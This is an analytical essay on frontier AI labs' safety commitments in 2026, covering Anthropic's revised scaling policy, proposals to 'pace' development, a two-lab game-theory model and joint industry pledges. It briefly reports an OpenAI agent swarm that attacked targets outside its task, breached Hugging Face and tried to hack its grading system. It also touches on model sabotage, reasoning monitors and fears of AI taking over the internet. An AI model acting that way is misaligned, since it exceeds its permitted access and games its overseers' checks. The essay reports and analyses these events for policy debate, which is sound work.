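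Anthropic asks for stronger outside review than it promises. It wants evaluators to see unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish their disagreements, with few restrictions beyond confidentiality. But it held a veto over METR's review of the August report, which it published two months after making this proposal.

It asks governments for less on security and proof than it recommends to its peers. The proposed law would not require SL4 or controls that apply to the chief executive. The change in the burden of proof may matter more. If an evaluator examined a model and could not tell whether it was dangerous, the developer would have failed to make the strong argument that the recommendations call for, but an agency might have no grounds to intervene under the law.

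The proposed penalties also leave a gap around risk reports. Anthropic recommends civil penalties, rising with a company's global revenue, for failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but it does not list a missing risk report among these failures. A missing report is among the violations that would let an agency fine a developer or stop it deploying further models, but Anthropic offers this power as a possible approach and leaves the choice to policymakers. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or let it act only on specified violations and never on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with nothing to act on, so the choice of evaluator would be very important. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators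 and assigning the best ones to developers at random.

Anthropic also opposes any federal law that would override state laws on catastrophic risk unless that law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. Dario Amodei repeated the point in November and added that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points but calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

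The second half of the framework covers work no lab could do alone, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators for essential workers, and helping water utilities and hospitals patch their software. Anthropic admits it has much less to offer on how society could withstand a loss of control over AI.

### Requests from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its nearest equivalent in the same month, a blueprint for a federal framework on the most capable AI systems. It appeared on 2 June, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, treats the blueprint as a proposal to Congress, so it belongs with the requests to government. OpenAI later backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require labs to embed outside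 evaluators in their development work, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body to test frontier models. The proposal is partly a recommendation and partly a request, because labs could set up such a body themselves but would probably need the government's help to make every developer submit to it. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the idea.

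### The September calls to slow down

The labs' staff pressed for slower AI development before their chief executives did. In July, employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help "buy time" for security and oversight. It had 1,386 employee signatures when Pielemeier (2026) compared it with three other open letters in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

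In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposes a plan and gives two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, breaching the AI platform Hugging Face and trying to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

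The case for slowing down depends on what researchers would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about more dangerous systems. Current models show many of the relevant faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Under "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

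| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside teams with "employee-like access" check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training | Each lab; Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The labs together, with government support for some forms of coordination |
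| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments |

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements in the third step by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War caps on missiles because each side would keep its deterrent.

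At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). After Amodei's essay, Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right" and then proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release.

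The three therefore agreed on more than they promised to do. Amodei and Altman each committed their company to evaluators without waiting for other labs, but both discussed slowing down as something for labs to do together. Musk's three-word endorsement did not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and his testing scheme could not start unless rivals took part.

### Obstacles

The first obstacle was President Donald Trump, who said that pacing would give China an advantage and, two days after the essay, called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. However, the White House backed an accord that month that included steps similar to embedded evaluators.

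Antitrust law was a less obvious difficulty. Competitors who agree to limit or delay what they produce risk breaking the law, even if their motive is safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei made the narrower claim that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Altman's statement that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption lends them some support. A lab can admit evaluators or strengthen its safeguards without any agreement with a competitor, but labs might need an exemption to agree on how fast to develop models.

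The labs also had commercial reasons not to slow down. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 as it continued its safety work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. The first step could still provide information despite these objections, but they seriously weaken the claim that it would slow anyone down.

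### Agreeing on what to limit

Labs that want to slow down together still need to agree on what to limit. Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal in November, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to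 each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Davidmanheim objects that labs divide text into pieces (tokens) differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and −log *p* adds up to 900 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its average is 900 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.69. If the second uses 1,800 tokens, its average is 0.50, and it seems to be far past the limit although it predicts no better. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a simple limit first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the labs would still have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki allowed for "other measurements"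 alongside perplexity.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that they call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". This is an industry-wide recommendation, but it is hard to test as a promise by OpenAI because outsiders would first have to establish that a system was superintelligent and that humans were losing control of it.

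Anthropic's requests to government had also grown since June. On the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said legislation should contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The June framework had no equivalent of the last two. A law had also become more likely, since Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may be unreceptive.

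Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), it delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This wait is short, but it applies whatever other labs do, unlike the coordinated limits in the September plan.

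### Who recommends what to everyone

The table separates advice to all developers from requests for laws. It also includes proposals from lab leaders' own essays and posts, which carry less weight than a company's formal policy.

| Measure | Recommended to every frontier lab by | Asked of governments by |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Anthropic, up to roughly SL4; Google DeepMind, up to SL4 in its 2025 framework | Anthropic, without a fixed level |
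| Internal monitoring | Anthropic, as part of the case against sabotage and misuse by insiders; OpenAI's Pachocki, as a condition for passing common limits | Anthropic, through embedded evaluators |
| Pre-release testing | SpaceXAI's Musk, with labs testing one another; Google DeepMind's Hassabis, through a standards body | Anthropic |
| Outside review | Anthropic | Anthropic; OpenAI, through the FRONTIER Act |
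| Pacing | Anthropic's Amodei; OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Pachocki; SpaceXAI's Musk, in general terms | Anthropic's Amodei |

Meta and Microsoft are missing because their 2025 frameworks cover only their own models. Pacing has the most support of any measure, from the leaders of three labs, but they disagree about what to limit and have mostly made it conditional on what the others do. Only two labs have made recommendations on weight security, but both used the same published scale, so an outsider could at least compare them.

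## The case for recommending a measure without committing to it

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but it wants the law to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic defends such differences between what it recommends and what it does by arguing that a measure that is wise for the whole industry can be unwise for one lab to adopt alone. In February 2026 it used this collective action argument to justify withdrawing its promise to pause.

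### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Even the early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exceptions to its promise, according to GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

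Before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from more modest ones and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. With a careless rival close behind, both arrangements could lead to the same decision. They differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it would once have paused by default and would now continue. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that still don't depend on its rivals.

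Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no lab could meet the highest requirements alone. For the third, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced similar concerns.

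### Total risk depends on every developer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues first that the total risk from AI matters to society, not one lab's share of it. Suppose that each of five labs has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one lab stops, it removes its own risk, but the total falls only to about 7.8 per cent, roughly four fifths of the original.

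Critics worry that each of the five labs could reason that it contributes less than two percentage points of the risk and that the others will carry on anyway, so it may carry on too. If they all reason this way, the risk stays at 9.6 per cent, so marginal risk reasoning can excuse a high absolute risk. Anthropic's definition of such reasoning refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are unavoidable only if Anthropic's own conduct has no influence on them.

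The reasoning also applies better to some dangers than to others. A terrorist needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so withdrawing one of five equivalent models may change very little. But the risk that a lab's own model will sabotage the lab is no smaller when rivals have dangerous models too.

Anthropic's answer is mainly to require disclosures and extra approvals for such reasoning in its policy. GovAI doubts that disclosure can replace a pause, because a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would cause less alarm than a pause would. But GovAI also sees a problem with keeping the old promise and relying on its escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The new policy reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because a lab that wants to release a dangerous model still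 benefits from describing its share of the risk as small.

### A lone pause lets the least careful lab set the pace

Anthropic fears that if one lab stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

One objection is that a pause by one lab would still do some good. In the example above, it would remove almost a fifth of the risk. It might also slow the other labs, since they would have one less leader to chase. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". GovAI thinks a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem.

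Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that in the current political climate a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. A lab that is in the lead may be more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as an excuse for falling behind. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. That doubt is a reason not to promise a pause, but it leaves open whether Anthropic should ever choose one.

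Two small slowdowns this year provide some evidence. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and this delay did not follow any particular incident (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

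Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its plans. A leading lab can apparently slow down alone for a few weeks without serious harm to its business. But the security that Anthropic recommends for the most capable models might take years to build, and a six-week delay is poor evidence of how much a pause that long would harm a lab. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

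### A lab that falls behind loses influence

Anthropic expects that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and to benefit the public if a pause lasted long enough for rivals to overtake them. This argument has some merit, because new kinds of misbehaviour often appear first in the most capable models, and a lab without such a model has less to study. Governments may also give it less attention.

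Amodei describes another way a leading lab has influence, which he calls the "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. Amodei thinks all this works best for the leading company.

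But any lab in the race can use the same argument. Each can regard itself as the careful one, match the speed of its least careful rival, and blame that rival for the speed. Critics of the rewrite add that a lab that always keeps up with a reckless competitor has to give up some of the care that was supposed to justify its place in the race. Governments can reason the same way about other countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead.

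Mowshowitz also points out that a lab racing to the front to set an example encourages others to race too. By Amodei's own account, a company that is not in the lead can still push others to improve, though less strongly. Being overtaken would therefore reduce Anthropic's influence without ending it, and Anthropic has to weigh that loss against how much its lead speeds up the race.

A lab's stance on binding rules is one sign of whether it uses the argument sincerely or for convenience. If a lab races only because others do, it should welcome a law that slows everyone. GovAI, analysing the rewrite, thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning called for, while Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation did not look likely. Anthropic has since asked for much more. Its June framework offered governments ways to block dangerous releases, and in November, Ortutay reports, Amodei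 called for laws that would also block the training of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Asking for a law is easier for a company than obeying one, but Anthropic's position is more consistent now than it was in February.

### Recommend to all, promise less alone

If a lone pause would achieve little and the careful lab would lose its influence, it seems that a lab should recommend strict measures to everyone and promise only what it can sensibly do by itself. But Anthropic had already promised more, and people had relied on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many had made important decisions based on promises that Anthropic broke in version 3 of the policy. Other critics recall Anthropic employees describing the policy as a way of tying the company to the mast, and say that some people chose their careers partly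 on that basis.

Defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision and had an escape clause. GovAI accepts that the commitment was conditional, but says Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea, and regrets that the original policy seemed to contain them.

The escape clause is a weaker defence than it appears. It applied when a less careful rival had reached a threshold or was about to, and Anthropic withdrew the promise without claiming that this had happened. Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked the clause when necessary. Karnofsky concedes that this would not have been obviously wrong, but argues that staff need to know which safety work to put first, and that ambitious but achievable goals help them more than ideals they will probably abandon.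 GovAI also prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. These are good reasons to change the policy, but they do not excuse Anthropic for letting people rely on the old one for more than two years.

The conclusion also leaves Anthropic doing less than it says safety requires. Mowshowitz observes that if the recommendations describe what would keep the industry safe, anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own standard. One example is the 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, whereas six of 60 to 90 days would add 360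 to 540. Anthropic can answer that it supports the longer wait because a law would make its rivals wait too, which explains why the two figures differ but doesn't make 84 days enough.

### Costly thresholds and honest reporting

Anthropic had another reason for dropping the promise to pause, one that does not depend on competitors. As GovAI explains, a lab has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it means having to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards. The public may then get a misleading picture of the risk.

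The incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic says it often was in what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models tend to appear before such studies end. When the evidence is this unclear, a lab can delay a declaration for a long time without saying anything clearly false.

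Karnofsky therefore prefers reports that do not automatically stop a release, and Mowshowitz agrees that this makes them more likely to be honest and complete. One objection is that Anthropic could have kept the consequences and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz relays a critic's point that if a company does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, even if it deserves credit for noticing. Anthropic's record also suggests that a company can resist the incentive when the burden is bearable. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards although it was unsure whether they were needed, and it later described the burden as reasonable.

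The evidence since February is mixed. In August Anthropic reported that it had not crossed the automated research threshold, even though crossing it would no longer have triggered an unconditional pause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This may have been an honest disagreement, and it shows that lower stakes do not guarantee an early declaration. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The timing fits the theory that labs are more candid when a declaration has milder consequences for them, but milder consequences also mean that a lab has to do less once it has crossed the threshold.

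### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the Anthropic policy is meant to restore part of the old promise for situations in which caution would not put the company at a disadvantage. It sets out three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises | Likely position in early December 2026 |
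|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Probably does not apply, because rivals are too close |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does | Probably does not apply, because it takes only one exception to rule it out |
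| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay | Could apply at any time, with no capability threshold |

The lead scenario comes closest to the old pause. It covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as one it has built, so the company's November announcement, which Zinner quotes, may already meet half of the condition. The other half, a lead over rivals, is harder to meet when US labs are only months apart. The promise also limits how much Anthropic would give up by pausing. If it paused with a four-month lead, it could resume once its rivals had closed most of the gap, whether or not it had made its models safe.

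Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if all of its competitors qualify as careful. A single careless one would therefore free Anthropic from the duty to match the others, including any duty to delay, though the upleveling rule might still require it to copy particular safeguards.

The table has no scenario for a close competitor with weaker safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case. He presumes that Anthropic would then proceed if it thought it was sufficiently better than that competitor. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, and if it relied on marginal risk to continue, it would have to publish its reasoning and obtain the extra approvals. None of this would require it to stop. The appendix therefore omits the case that the collective action argument is about, in which a commitment would be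 hardest to keep.

Karnofsky sees the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't expect it to solve the coordination problem. Labs cannot easily see one another's safeguards, or even the abilities of models that rivals use only internally. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had proof that its competitors were careful, it might have to make a large sacrifice by pausing even if nobody thought it would help. The same lack of information makes the existing promises hard to test, since a critic would have to show that Anthropic had clear evidence and ignored it.

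Other labs have also reserved room to respond to their rivals, but from different starting positions. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements after a rival's poorly protected release, but only if it rigorously confirmed the release, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly, and remained more protective than the other developer. This resembles Anthropic's old escape clause because OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may loosen them. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its own adoption might depend on other labs, but it named no trigger or minimum level of protection, so its reservation was the broadest of the three.

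A lab can also say that it expects to pause under certain conditions. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, but it makes clear that the company would need proof that its rivals were slowing down or pausing too.

### A game with two labs

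A simple game helps show when conditional promises can work. Two labs each choose once whether to be careful or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and measure how much each lab values the outcome, including its safety.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Both labs do best if both are careful. But a careful lab gets nothing if its rival races, so its decision depends on how much it trusts the rival. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be careful expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though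 it would prefer that neither did.

Anything that makes careful behaviour easier to verify can change the outcome of this game. Evaluators inside both labs might raise each lab's confidence that the other will be careful from 60 to 80 per cent, and being careful would then have an expected payoff of 3.2, against 2.8 for racing. A unilateral promise would work even better if the rival were sure it would be kept, because the rival would then get 4 by being careful too and only 3 by racing. If the labs' incentives are like this, Anthropic's old promise was more valuable than critics of unilateral action allow, provided that others believed it.

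In the table's terms, the dispute over lone pauses is about the payoff to a careful lab whose rival races. Anthropic's argument depends on that payoff being close to the 0 shown. If a lone pause reduced the total risk enough, or won over enough people, to raise the payoff to 2.5, a lab would do better to be careful whatever its rival did.

Now suppose that a lab racing alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it expects whoever builds the most powerful AI first to dominate the market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Being careful is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* to be greater than 2. Since a probability can't be greater than 1, even a lab that is certain its rival will be careful does better by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Axios headline refers to. Even if each lab promised to be careful as long as the other was,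 both would have an interest in breaking that promise when the time came to keep it.

Karnofsky thinks the real situation is even less promising, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down, it has no reason even to sign an agreement.

Labs that played the game repeatedly could punish a racer by racing in the next round, but this threat is weak if one round might give the winner a decisive lead. Otherwise, someone outside the game has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 makes racing against a careful rival worse than also being careful, although a lab that distrusts its rival may still race. With a penalty of more than 2, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does. These figures assume that the enforcer catches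 every racer. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be more than 4 to make care the better choice in every case.

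## Pledges that several labs have signed together

In the two-lab game, a lab that distrusts its rival races even though it would prefer that both be careful. Rivals might avoid this by making the same promise at the same time. A joint pledge is a single set of commitments that several companies sign, not a group of similar policies. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, but each wrote its own and can change it without asking the others. Amodei and Altman likewise promised in September to admit outside evaluators, but in separate statements.

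When several labs sign the same pledge, outsiders can hold them all to one standard. But a lab has little reason to trust its rivals to keep the pledge unless it can see whether they are doing so, or expects someone to penalise them if they don't. The pledge's value therefore depends largely on whether an outsider could tell from public evidence that a signatory had broken it.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

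In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Joe Biden's administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about managing risks with one another, governments and researchers
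- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to show that content is AI-generated, such as watermarks
- publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

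An outsider could easily detect a breach of some of these promises, such as the release of a model without any report on its capabilities. Poor protection of model weights is much harder to see until someone steals them, and researchers who later scored the companies gave them particularly low marks for weight security. Promises to "invest" or "prioritise" are hard to break because the companies named no amount.

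Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies promised to test their models without explaining how the results would affect their decisions about release. A company could therefore find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test. The companies also agreed to release weights "only when intended", which let each company decide when to release them.

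The White House did not name an inspector or set a penalty. It promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and to pursue an executive order and legislation. Five days after the White House announced the pledge, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Ee and O'Brien thought the government's support for information sharing might ease other researchers' worries that antitrust law could limit cooperation on safety.

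The commitments have no fixed end date. In a further round in September 2023, companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments arguably still apply, unless state or European laws count as replacements.

Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the pledge would help or hinder regulation. OpenAI has since used it to argue for federal rules. The company's June 2026 paper, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" for such rules.

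### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Unlike the first White House pledge, this one had signatories from outside the United States, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each company thus agreed to write its own policy, which partly explains why so many labs now have a safety framework.

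Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, nineteen months after the summit. The pledge had twenty signatories, so at least eight had published nothing that METR counted. They faced no formal penalty because the pledge was voluntary.

The signatories' strongest promise is much harder to check. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said they had committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Each company assesses its own models and decides what counts as sufficient. A careless company could break the promise without realising it. To prove the breach, an outsider would need evidence about both the danger and the safeguards.

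### The secret review scheme of August 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a process for examining frontier models before release. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days for the examination, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

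On 4 August, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies discussed a draft arrangement at the White House. They agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The arrangement is only loosely a joint pledge, because the government wrote the text and each company can decide whether to submit a model.

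Nolan pieces together the main terms from press reports and an unnamed source:

- The scheme covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. The source said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk".
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it.
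- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

The restriction on employees could be valuable because many proposals to regulate AI overlook models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. But if a company never plans to release a model, no launch date triggers a review, so the scheme may miss some of the riskiest internal systems.

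An outsider could not tell from public evidence whether a company had broken this arrangement. The public doesn't know which models are covered, and under the June order the test for deciding this may be classified. A company that submits nothing may also be exercising its right not to take part. Companies can announce that they have cooperated, as Google did in July after giving the government early access to a model, but the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether a company cooperated.

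Although the scheme is voluntary, it may still put pressure on labs to take part. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security. A lab that declines a review therefore has some reason to fear a compulsory measure. This pressure comes from the government's other powers, and neither the lab nor the public can predict when officials will use them.

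Critics attacked the scheme for opposite reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the administration was in effect creating a licensing system. Publishing the rules would help settle which of them is right. The scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also means that nobody reviews the Chinese open-weight models that most concern Washington.

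### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI met Trump at the White House and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump also signed it and published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

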